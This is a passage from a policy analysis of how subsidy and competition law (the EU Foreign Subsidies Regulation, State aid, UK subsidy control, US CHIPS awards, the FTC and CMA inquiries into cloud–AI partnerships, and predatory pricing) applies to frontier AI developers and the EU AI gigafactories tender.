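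The licences show that a commitment can share out a subsidised advantage, not just withdraw the subsidy. This could be risky for frontier AI, because the regulation's list of possible commitments includes licensing technology and publishing research results. Either might help competitors catch up with a subsidised developer, but published details of a model's hacking ability would also help criminals. The regulation requires a remedy to be proportionate and to fix the distortion, but it doesn't mention checking whether the technology is safe to release.

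The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, best shows how the Commission gets evidence when there is no merger or tender to review. In April 2024 the Commission ordered inspections of Nuctech's offices in Europe. Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries asked the EU courts to suspend the order, but lost in August 2024 and again on appeal in March 2025. Their main challenge was still pending in July 2026. In December 2025 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation into possible grants, tax breaks and cheap finance. It has not yet proved that any of them distorted competition.

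The Commission's powers are much stronger than those of the American committees that examined Chinese models. EU officials can enter a company's European offices and copy its records. They can inspect premises in another country only if its government doesn't object. But if a company fails to provide the information the Commission needs to judge whether a contribution conferred a benefit, the Commission may assume that the contribution did.

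Even with these powers, the Commission took 20 months to move from inspecting Nuctech to opening an in-depth investigation. If it meets its 18-month target for the investigation, the case will end in June 2027, more than three years after the inspections. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### The first three years of enforcement

By 31 May 2026 the Commission had received 273 merger notifications, or about 100 a year, compared with the 30 to 40 a year it had expected. It had closed 247 after a preliminary review, the parties had withdrawn four, and 19 were still under preliminary review. The Commission had opened in-depth investigations into the other three: the e& and ADNOC deals and, on 28 May, the Chinese company JD.com's purchase of the German electronics retailer Ceconomy.

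About 97% of the mergers that had completed preliminary review by then did not go on to an in-depth investigation. The European Commission says this is in line with ordinary EU merger control. The figure suggests that many companies file for deals that pose no problem. It doesn't show whether the Commission cleared harmful deals, and nobody has studied how competition developed after the clearances.

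Public tenders produced far more submissions, with 5,150 from 863 tenders. Most were declarations from bidders below the threshold for a full notification, and 733 were notifications. The Commission opened four in-depth investigations. Three ended when bidders withdrew from tenders for Bulgarian trains and a Romanian solar park. In the fourth, the Commission found that subsidies to a Chinese train maker had made a consortium's bid for a Lisbon metro line unduly advantageous. The consortium stayed in the tender by switching to a Polish supplier.

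The Commission describes the withdrawals as evidence that the regulation deters companies that don't want to reveal the support they receive. That may be right, but a company might also withdraw because a long investigation would cost it more than the contract is worth. Since the cases closed without a final decision, they don't show that the bids were distorted.

There are also signs that many bidders never file. The share of large tenders with at least one submission rose from 40% to 70% in the first two years, then fell to 45% in late 2025.

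The Commission has opened two in-depth investigations on its own initiative, into Nuctech and the wind turbine maker Goldwind, and neither had finished by July. Wolters Kluwer's *The Guidelines on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission also raided the headquarters of the shopping platform Temu in late 2025.

Businesses mostly support the regulation's aims but complain about the cost of complying. A multinational has to trace contributions from governments across many countries, including ordinary transactions that it considers irrelevant. Companies also find it hard to predict what the Commission will call a distortion. Bidders often submit incomplete forms, and officials then have to seek the missing information during a 20-working-day review that they can't pause.

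The Commission concluded that the regulation is "fit for purpose" and needs no structural change, though it accepts that the tender forms may impose a disproportionate burden. Baker McKenzie's *Belgium foreign subsidies regulation here to stay largely unchanged* (2026) notes that the review included no legislative proposal and no new thresholds. The Commission could still change the notification thresholds without a new law, because the regulation lets it amend them once by delegated act. White & Case's *The FSR turns three* (2026) lists higher thresholds, simpler procedures, more reporting exemptions and shorter tender forms as potential changes. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the Commission plans a draft in autumn 2026 and adoption in 2027.

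Exempting ordinary commercial transactions from reporting would let few subsidies go unnoticed, since these transactions rarely conceal one. Raising the turnover threshold would be worse for screening AI deals. It would spare large, mostly harmless deals, but it would also exempt more purchases of young technology companies, which the Commission would then have to find itself.

No AI developer appears among the cases that the July review names. But it doesn't identify the 247 mergers that the Commission closed at the preliminary stage, so some of them may have involved AI companies.

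### How a frontier developer would fare

Suppose a developer based outside the EU sells €400 million of model access a year to European customers. Two Gulf sovereign funds have each paid $1 billion for about 5% of its shares, on the same terms as private investors. Its home government has guaranteed its $10 billion loan for ten years.

The developer is active in the EU because it sells services there. The guarantee is a financial contribution, and it is specific because only one company receives it. The share purchases are also financial contributions if the funds act for their governments, but on these terms they confer no benefit.

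At a market interest rate of 9%, the guarantee was worth $200 million a year. The Commission wouldn't need to settle on that figure to rule out the €4 million presumption, because on a $10 billion loan, a saving of less than 0.02 percentage points a year would exceed €4 million over three years. The developer could win at this stage only by showing that it paid almost the full market price for the guarantee.

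The guarantee doesn't count as unlimited, because it has a maximum amount and an end date, so the Commission would have to analyse the indicators in full. A government that promised to cover all of the developer's debts would face the stricter presumption, but it could avoid this by setting a very high limit. A limit of $100 billion for a developer with $10 billion of debt would have almost the same effect on lenders as no limit.

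No one would have to notify the Commission of any of this support when the developer received it, because neither fund has gained control and a loan isn't a merger. The Commission would have to notice the guarantee and start a case itself, which could take as long as the Nuctech case.

If the developer bought a European software company with sales of €600 million, it would have to notify the Commission. The sovereign funds' $2 billion would put it over the €50 million threshold even though those investments conferred no benefit. The Commission would then have 25 working days for a preliminary review and at most 125 more for an in-depth investigation, or about seven months if it didn't pause the review. If the target had sales of only €80 million, the developer would have to notify the deal only if the Commission asked it to.

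The guarantee's present value was $1.28 billion, or about 13% of the loan. If the developer paid for the takeover entirely from the guaranteed loan, the subsidy would be worth about 13% of the purchase price, which might be enough to outbid a competitor. The developer could reply that it would have paid the same price without the guarantee, and the Commission would look for internal valuations and signs that other buyers had stayed away. In a merger review, the Commission could consider only subsidies granted in the previous three years. It could examine an older guarantee only in an own-initiative case, where the limit is ten years.

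If no takeover is involved, the most convincing theory of harm would be that cheap credit let the developer buy chips that its European rivals needed. The Commission would need evidence of a chip shortage and of how the developer used the loan. The developer might answer that its models make European companies more productive. To pass the balancing test, it would have to show that it couldn't have provided those models on the same scale without the guarantee.

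The solution in the e& case wouldn't transfer well to AI developers. A telecoms group can keep its European networks financially separate from the rest of its business, but an AI developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Even a fully independent European subsidiary would sell a model that the guaranteed loan had paid for. A simpler commitment would be to raise the guarantee fee from 1% to 3% of the loan. At a market rate of 9%, that would remove the future benefit without requiring the developer to publish or license any of its technology.

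## Reviews of a government's own AI subsidies

The EU's State aid rules, not the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, cover money that EU governments give to companies. They generally require a government to get the European Commission's approval before it pays. Britain replaced those rules after leaving the EU, and its public bodies now mostly assess their own subsidies. The United States has no body that reviews subsidies in general.

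### Approval before payment in the EU

State aid is the EU's term for a subsidy from a member state. EU law prohibits aid that distorts or threatens to distort competition, if it affects trade between member states. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) explains that the Commission can still approve aid for certain purposes. To count as state aid, support must confer a benefit and favour certain firms, as in trade law, and it must also come from state resources and result from a state's own decision. These last two conditions matter a great deal for the EU's AI gigafactories.

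A government that plans to grant aid must notify the Commission and pay nothing until the Commission decides. If the government breaks this standstill duty, a competitor can ask a national court to stop the payment. The Commission can also order the government to recover unlawful aid with interest, going back ten years, if it finds the aid incompatible with EU law. For frontier AI, the standstill is the most useful part of the system, because recovering money years later doesn't undo a training run.

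The Commission has two months from a complete notification for its preliminary review. It can decide that the measure isn't aid, approve it, or open an in-depth investigation if it has serious doubts about whether EU law allows the aid. A competitor can ask the EU courts to annul an approval by arguing that the Commission should have had such doubts. If the Commission misses the deadline, the government can give notice that it is going ahead, and the Commission then has 15 working days to respond. The Commission has a non-binding target of finishing an in-depth investigation within 18 months.

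In practice the first stage often lasts longer than two months. Governments usually discuss a draft with Commission officials before they notify it, and those talks have no deadline. The two-month period starts only when the Commission has all the information it needs.

### Market terms, exemptions and research aid

A government can avoid this process if its investment passes the private-investor test. Officials normally accept a share purchase if private investors buy at the same time and price and supply a significant part of the money. The aim of creating jobs or strengthening national security doesn't count in the state's favour, because a private investor would not accept a lower return for it. The test is fairly easy to pass when investors are enthusiastic about AI, because a state fund that buys shares on the same terms as them gives no subsidy in law, even if everyone in the funding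 round has paid too much.

Aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years needs no approval. Larger aid can qualify for a block exemption, which lets governments support activities such as research without notifying the European Commission of each measure. The Commission says the vast majority of research aid measures use this route. The current exemption expires on 31 December 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a new version before then. The current version lets a government give a company up to €35 million for an industrial research project, as long as it pays only a limited share of the costs. That could support a start-up's experiments, but a subsidy large enough to matter to a leading developer would normally need approval.

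For research aid above the exemption's limits, the government has to identify a market failure, such as risk so high that companies would do too little research without help. It must also show that the aid changes what the company does, which is why the company has to apply before starting work. The aid must be no larger than necessary, and the Commission weighs its benefits against the harm to competition.

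A frontier developer seeking a subsidy for an ordinary commercial model would struggle to meet the first of these conditions, because private investors already fund such work heavily. It would have a better case for research whose results it couldn't keep to itself, such as methods for finding security flaws in any company's models.

### Self-assessment in Britain

Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 does not generally require public bodies to get approval for subsidies. A public body checks its own subsidy against seven principles. The subsidy should serve a specific policy objective, be proportionate, and change the recipient's behaviour. It shouldn't normally pay for something the recipient would have funded anyway. The body must consider whether another policy would work better, limit the harm to competition and investment within the UK, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm.

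For the largest subsidies, the public body must send its assessment to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority. The unit has 30 working days to publish a report, and the public body must then wait another five working days before granting the subsidy. When the Act took effect in January 2023, referral was compulsory above £10 million, or above £5 million in certain sensitive industries. The government consulted on changing these thresholds in late 2024, so a public body needs to check the regulations in force. Ministers can also require a referral.

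In its report, the unit evaluates how well the public body has applied the principles. The report is advisory, so the body can go ahead even if the unit finds its evidence poor. A competitor can challenge the decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, usually within a month of its publication. The tribunal considers only whether the decision was lawful and rational.

A review of thirty working days would suit a developer that needs a quick decision, but self-assessment is less reliable when a ministry wants a national AI champion. In the hypothetical loan guarantee, the ministry offering it would make the first estimate of what banks would charge without it. If the ministry estimated 7%, the guarantee wouldn't count as a subsidy and the unit wouldn't review it. The Act also exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security, which could cover some support for models with military uses.

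### Federal support in the United States

In the United States, Congress sets the conditions for each federal programme, and states and cities set their own. The closest thing to a general check on federal loans and guarantees is a 1990 budget law, which makes agencies estimate their lifetime cost in advance. Under that law, the government could not treat the hypothetical guarantee as pure income. With expected losses of 3% a year and a fee of 1%, the guarantee would cost taxpayers roughly $200 million a year. That estimate does not include the effect on competitors.

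The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides the nearest example of a detailed review. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories. Companies submitted financial projections, and officials examined whether each project was viable and how much help it needed. The department and the company then agreed on non-binding terms, and the department did further checks before signing a final award. It paid in instalments as the company reached agreed milestones.

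The CHIPS Act set security conditions. For ten years, a recipient can't significantly expand chip production in China or other "countries of concern", with some exceptions for older types of chips. It also can't knowingly do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations, or license such technology to them. The Commerce Department can recover the entire award if a company breaks these rules. A similar programme for frontier AI could require developers to protect their models from theft, but Congress would have to write that condition into it. The CHIPS Act has no equivalent of the EU's balancing test, which considers the harm to competitors that receive no subsidy.

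An award can also change after the review. In August 2025 the government agreed to turn Intel's unpaid grants, along with money from a related defence programme, into shares. Intel had been due to receive the money without giving up any shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion. An EU official who applied the private-investor test to the share purchase alone would probably find no benefit, since the government paid less than the market price.

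### OpenAI's request

The American system works differently when no programme exists. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office to ask for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain. It also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid.

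The letter attracted wide attention in early November, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested the government might "backstop" the financing of chips. She withdrew the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other developers would replace any that failed. Senators including Elizabeth Warren asked in letters whether taxpayers could end up covering the industry's losses.

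Altman's denial doesn't contradict the letter, because the letter requested guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI's own data centres. But the tax credit could have been worth far more to OpenAI than a guarantee. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so a 35% credit would be worth $13.3 billion if every cost qualified. That is about ten times the value of the hypothetical guarantee, and a promise not to bail out developers doesn't rule out the credit.

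In the EU, a government that wanted to grant these requests would have had to notify the Commission of a specific measure, and the Commission would have published a decision with reasons. In Washington, officials answered in public statements, which don't bind a later administration or Congress.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU is trying to support frontier AI with a scheme designed to keep most of the public money outside its own State aid rules. On 30 July 2026 the Commission announced a tender for seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very large models. It hopes that up to €10 billion of EU and national money will attract another €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states have joined, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site.

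The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating states, runs the tender. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe a purchase commitment, not a grant. The EU and national authorities agree to buy compute from each site for five years. The winning companies build and run the sites, and payments begin when a site is ready to operate, at most 18 months after the contract is signed.

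| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if available | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The chip figures are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor launched in 2022. The participating states must at least match the EU's money. After expansion, each site would need at least 120 or 150 megawatts of power for computing, depending on its size. All seven together would have 930 megawatts, slightly less than a one-gigawatt data centre.

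### What public money would cover at one site

The EU may pay for compute worth up to 17% of a site's investment in computing equipment. For a €4 billion investment, that comes to €680 million, and a matching national contribution would bring the total to €1.36 billion, or 34%.

A site that costs €4 billion would probably receive less, because the 17% doesn't apply to the building or general utilities. If equipment made up 70% of the €4 billion, the EU's maximum would be €476 million. The EU's contribution to a medium site can't exceed €500 million in any case.

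| Case for a €4 billion site | EU money | National match | Public share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site, all spending on equipment | €680 million | €680 million | 34% |
| Medium site, all spending on equipment | €500 million | €500 million | 25% |
| Either size, 70% spent on equipment | €476 million | €476 million | 24% |
| Large site, first-phase money only | €200 million | €200 million | 10% |
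| Medium site, first-phase money only | €100 million | €100 million | 5% |

A large site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, a 150-megawatt site, the minimum size for a large site, would cost about $5.7 billion including the building, so it couldn't qualify for the full amount.

The last two rows of the table matter most at present, because the EU has committed only €1 billion across all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts this firm commitment with the headline figure of €30 billion. With national matching, the committed money comes to €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year, which is about what Anthropic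 spent on compute every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether State aid rules apply

The EU's own contribution isn't State aid, because it doesn't come from a member state. It is less clear whether the matching national money is State aid. In guidance issued before the tender, EuroHPC JU argues that this money doesn't result from a decision by the state that pays it, because member states have no role in evaluating or selecting the bids. EuroHPC JU warns that a state would weaken this argument if it agreed to fund only projects in a single country, since it would then have some control over who received its money.

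A state can pay more than the EU does, but the extra amount must follow State aid rules. If the EU paid €680 million towards a site and the host country wanted to pay €1 billion, the extra €320 million would need the Commission's approval or an exemption.

A losing bidder could challenge this arrangement. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), EuroHPC JU's governing board, on which the participating states have seats, selects the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. Each state also agrees in advance to support sites on its own territory, and the states that fund a site will sit on a public body that must approve any change in control of the site. The argument that the states don't decide who gets the money is plausible if they stay out of the selection in practice, but it would be safer if the EU courts had confirmed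 it for this scheme.

Some governments also have ties to the bidders. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists the Spanish government and the government of Catalonia as members of a consortium with Banco Santander, the telecoms company Telefónica and others. The tender allows public bodies to take part, but any money they invest in the consortium is separate from their agreed purchases of compute. That investment would count as State aid unless it passed the private-investor test.

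The purchase commitment may also benefit a consortium. Bidders compete partly on price, and EuroHPC JU expects discounts for such a large, long-term order. But even at a market price, the early commitment could make it easier for a consortium to borrow, so a reviewer would have to ask whether a private company with the same need for compute would have made it.

Global Trade Alert (2026) lists the January regulation as a "certainly harmful" financial grant that is already in force. The regulation allowed upfront payments for equipment, but the tender replaced them with purchases, and no site has received any money yet.

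AI developers could receive a second subsidy when the authorities distribute the compute they have bought. Under the Council's regulation, the EU can give free access to European projects that develop open frontier models and win an EU-wide competition. It will also give small companies free access for their own innovation. State aid rules shouldn't apply to the EU's share, but each member state will allocate its own share. If France chose a French developer and gave it €50 million of compute, the decision would clearly be France's, so the aid would need approval or an exemption.

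### Delays and doubts about the scheme

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December because nobody had bid. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders still had three weeks left and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

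National budgets caused a further delay. A notice of 5 November in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to let governments complete their budget procedures and commit their money. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" but said governments had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts. The Council's regulation had required those governments to commit their share before the tender opened.

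El Derecho reports that the deadline for large sites has since moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and begin construction that year.

Virkkunen said the Commission had expected four or five proposals but received 77, covering 60 sites. Those proposals didn't commit anyone to invest. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's interviews with three anonymous participants, who now doubt the business model. Their main concern is that few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* also reports that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics, but Telia and Nokia have formed a new consortium to bid.

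Fakti.bg also reports two complaints that are partly mistaken. One is that public money covers only AI chips, but EuroHPC JU's guidance also includes storage, networking, software and dedicated cooling. The other is that sites must divide their compute equally between training and using models, when customers mostly want to use them. The tender requires a 50–50 split at medium sites, but between development platforms and ready-made AI services. The split applies only to the compute that public authorities buy, and they can change it in later contracts.

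Other critics question whether the scheme will make Europe more independent. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get them. American cloud companies can also rent part of a site, and the services they sell from it don't have to meet all of the tender's rules on European control. A large share of the money could therefore go to foreign suppliers, although European users would still gain computing capacity under European law.

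A more basic objection is that some of the data centres would be built without the subsidy. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, wants to build a gigafactory near Prague. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the company's data centre there is already under construction and will operate even if the bid fails. Public money might still make the site larger or bring it into service sooner, but a reviewer applying the EU's research aid rules or the British principles would want evidence of that before approving the support. The gigafactory tender's main selection criteria cover technical quality, likely impact, financial viability and price, but not what the bidder would build without public money.

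## Competition inquiries into support from private firms

No subsidy authority reviews the roughly $18 billion that Amazon has invested in Anthropic, because trade law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation and the State aid rules apply only to support that a government provides or directs. Support from private firms is a matter for competition authorities, which examine whether a deal gives one company control over another or whether a powerful company is shutting out its rivals.

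### Why cloud companies fund AI developers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three of the largest deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Public reports at the time put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's separate investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

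A frontier developer is one of the biggest customers a cloud company can find for its computing power. One of the three investors listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. One also reasoned that it was risking little, because it could rent the chips to someone else or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

The investors wanted technology too. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Working with a leading developer also showed them what data centres they would need in future and helped them improve their own AI chips. The developers got scarce compute at a discount and a way to reach the cloud companies' business customers.

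| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The investor gets shares or a right to future profits | Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic |
| Revenue share | One partner receives part of the other's sales | Microsoft and OpenAI each share revenue with the other |
| Spending commitment | The developer promises to buy the investor's cloud services | Anthropic promised Amazon at least $4 billion and Google at least $3 billion |
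| Exclusivity | The developer must use the investor's cloud | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 |
| Discounts and credits | The investor charges less for compute, or gives some away | The companies keep the rates secret |

Anthropic's promise to Google was larger than Google's investment. Its promise to Amazon has since grown to at least $110 billion.

### Where $1 billion goes

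Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The companies haven't published how much of that money came back to Microsoft, so showing how the money moves requires a hypothetical deal.

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for new shares in a developer. Over four years, the developer spends $800 million of this on computing from the cloud company and $200 million on staff. Providing the computing costs the cloud company $500 million.

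| Step | Effect on the cloud company's cash |
|---|---|
| Buys shares | −$1,000 million |
| Receives cloud fees | +$800 million |
| Pays for chips, power and upkeep | −$500 million |
| Total | −$700 million |

If the developer then fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company loses $700 million instead of $1 billion. Its accounts also show $800 million of cloud revenue that it funded itself, which could make demand look stronger than it is. But the $300 million margin is a gain from the deal only if the developer would otherwise have bought its computing elsewhere, or not at all.

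The circular flow doesn't prove that the developer got favourable terms. If the shares were worth $1 billion and other large customers paid the same cloud prices, the developer got an ordinary market deal. But if those customers would have paid $1 billion for the same computing, the developer gained $200 million.

FTC staff tried to assess how much support AI developers received from partner firms. They found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. Advertised discounts can themselves be large, as Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. However, staff couldn't compare the partners' discounts with those that other large customers negotiate privately, so the study doesn't settle how much support the developers received.

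### The FTC study and its dissenters

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of anything. It sent orders to the five companies in January 2024 and received material until September. It asked for:

- the agreements and the reasons behind them
- their practical effects, such as on product releases and oversight
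- the companies' own analyses of competition
- documents on competition for chips and other inputs
- anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects

The FTC had better evidence than the House committees had on Chinese developers, because it obtained internal documents from both sides of each deal. But it had to protect trade secrets, so the version it published often conceals which company wrote a message.

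Staff identified three possible problems. The first was that partners might take compute that other developers needed. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that wanted chips for short periods. The message shows there was a shortage, but not that the partnership caused it, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

Developers might also find it hard to switch cloud providers. OpenAI was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their 2019 deal. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that builds its software around those chips would have to rewrite some of it to switch.

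The third concern was investors' access to confidential information. One investor received weekly revenue figures from its partner. All three investors develop their own AI models and may compete with the companies they fund.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in a press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Her staff, however, wrote that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

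All the commissioners supported publication, but two objected to the section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a study of three deals, finished within a year, couldn't support predictions about the industry. He became the commission's chairman days later.

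He was right about the predictions, but the contracts and internal messages are still good evidence of what the companies agreed and why, and he accepted that they were worth publishing. He also thought the commission should watch for large technology firms that control AI developers to reduce a competitive threat. The study imposed no obligations on anyone.

### Britain's tests of influence and control

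The CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, actual control of that policy ("de facto control"), or full legal control. It can also review a move from one of these levels to a higher one. The target must have enough turnover in the UK, or the companies must together supply more than 25% of a product or service there.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority became interested in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him four days later, possibly with Microsoft's help. Officials concluded, and Microsoft agreed, that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By then it was too late to review how Microsoft had acquired that influence, so officials could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

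The CMA examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. It gave heavy weight to recent changes to the deal. In January Microsoft had replaced its exclusivity over most new compute with a right of first refusal, and it had let OpenAI build capacity with other companies. The CMA made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition.

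The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* dates the launch of the formal inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March, but the CMA did the substantive examination over the previous 15 months. A long informal stage gives companies time to change a deal, which helped competition here because OpenAI gained other suppliers. The bigger missed opportunity for review was in 2019, when the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in Britain.

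The CMA has decided four other cases of this kind.

| Deal | Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, outside merger rules | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, cleared | Hiring the team and licensing its technology counted as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, outside merger rules | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small, so the CMA didn't need to rule on influence |
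| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, outside merger rules | Google had no material influence |

Only the Inflection decision considered harm to competition. The other decisions found that merger law did not cover the deals, which is weak evidence that the deals were harmless.

Some facts have changed since then. If British customers supplied about 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the company would now meet the £100 million turnover test. The CMA would still need a new deal that gave Amazon more influence before it could investigate, because it normally has only four months to act on an old one. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company and a promise of $250 billion in further cloud purchases, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new compute.

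EU merger law requires a lasting change of control, which is harder to show than material influence. But the European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to the OECD, confirms that hiring most of a start-up's key staff can count as a merger.

### When a dominant company shuts out rivals

The law on abuse of dominance applies to a company with so much market power that it can largely ignore its competitors. It doesn't require a change of control. The closest American equivalent is the Sherman Act's ban on monopolisation.

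The European Commission has used these powers against chipmakers several times. It fined Intel for paying computer makers to delay or halt products with a competitor's processors. In 2020 Broadcom promised to stop using discounts and other advantages to win more than half of a customer's orders for certain chips. A cloud company that used its investment to keep a developer from using other suppliers might face a similar case, but only if it was dominant.

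More recent inquiries concern AI directly. In March 2026 the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said officials were examining the entire AI chain, from energy and cloud services to models and applications, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*. They were already investigating Meta for blocking competing chatbots from WhatsApp. Meta had offered to let the chatbots in for a fee, and Ribera's team was considering whether that was enough.

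### A model sold below its running cost

A subsidised developer might use the subsidy to undercut its rivals until they leave the market. Competition lawyers call this predatory pricing, and they test for it by comparing the developer's prices with its costs.

EU courts presume an abuse when a dominant company charges less than its average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with output. If the price is above that but below average total cost, they look for evidence of a plan to eliminate a competitor. American courts usually require a price below variable cost and proof that the company could later recoup its losses by charging more. EU courts don't require proof of recoupment.

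Suppose a dominant developer charges $1.50 for a million tokens. Supplying them costs it $2, made up of $1.70 for chip rental and $0.30 for electricity and other running costs. Developing the model adds another $1.

| Price per million tokens | Compared with cost | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Below running cost | Presumed unlawful | Unlawful if recoupment is likely |
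| $2.50 | Above running cost, below full cost | Unlawful if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor | Usually lawful |
| $3.20 | Above full cost | Usually lawful | Lawful |

If the developer sells 200 trillion tokens a year at $1.50 per million, it loses $100 million a year on running costs alone, or $200 million over two years. Suppose a rival then leaves the market, and the developer can charge $0.50 more per million than competition would have allowed but loses a quarter of its sales. It would make an extra $75 million a year and need about two years and eight months to recover its losses. By then, other developers would probably have better models on sale, and cloud companies could offer open-weight ones. An American case, including one about cheap Chinese models, would therefore be hard to win.

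The $2 cost figure can also be disputed. Many developers rent chips under contracts they can't cancel. If the developer had to pay the rent anyway, it could claim that each extra million tokens cost it only $0.30, so a price of $1.50 would look profitable. An authority could answer that the developer signed the contract to serve these customers, so the rent was still avoidable when it decided to serve them.

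Support from private firms can also hide predatory pricing. If a cloud company that had invested in the developer rented it the same chips at half price, the running cost would fall to $1.15 and the developer would make $0.35 on every sale. An authority would then have to show that the cloud company was itself dominant and selling below cost, or that it controlled the developer closely enough to treat them as one business.

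The best European precedent is the Qualcomm case. Between 2009 and 2011, Qualcomm sold chips for mobile internet devices to Huawei and ZTE below cost to drive out a smaller competitor, Icera. The European Union reports that the Commission fined the company in 2019 and that an EU court confirmed the decision in 2024. A ruling that comes 13 years after the sales ended would be of little use to an AI developer.

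### Harm to quality, innovation and security

Competition authorities treat lower quality, less choice and slower innovation as harms even if prices stay the same. Intel's payments, for example, kept products off the market that buyers might have preferred.

In merger cases, officials often ask whether the combined company would make its products work badly with those of competitors. The Commission approved Broadcom's purchase of the software company VMware in 2023 after Broadcom promised to keep VMware's software open to a competing hardware supplier. A year later it examined whether Nvidia would use its purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, to harm rival software and chip suppliers. It cleared that deal without conditions, partly because many of the relevant tools were open source or in wide use.

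Officials can treat security in the same way when customers care about it. If two developers competed to sell banks the model that was hardest to hack, and one bought the other, the buyer could cut its security testing with less fear of losing customers. Officials could look for evidence of this in internal documents and interviews with the banks. But they would miss safety risks to bystanders, as they would under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

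In an April 2026 interview, while the Commission was preparing new merger guidelines, Ribera said she wanted companies to know that innovation, sustainability and resilience count alongside price, according to Banker's *Еврокомисар Тереса Рибера атакува призивите за разхлабване на правилата за сливания* (2026). She admitted that these effects take longer to appear and are harder to judge than short-term prices. She also rejected calls to relax merger rules so that Europe could build corporate champions, because a company with few rivals has less reason to invest.

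### Whether competition makes AI safer

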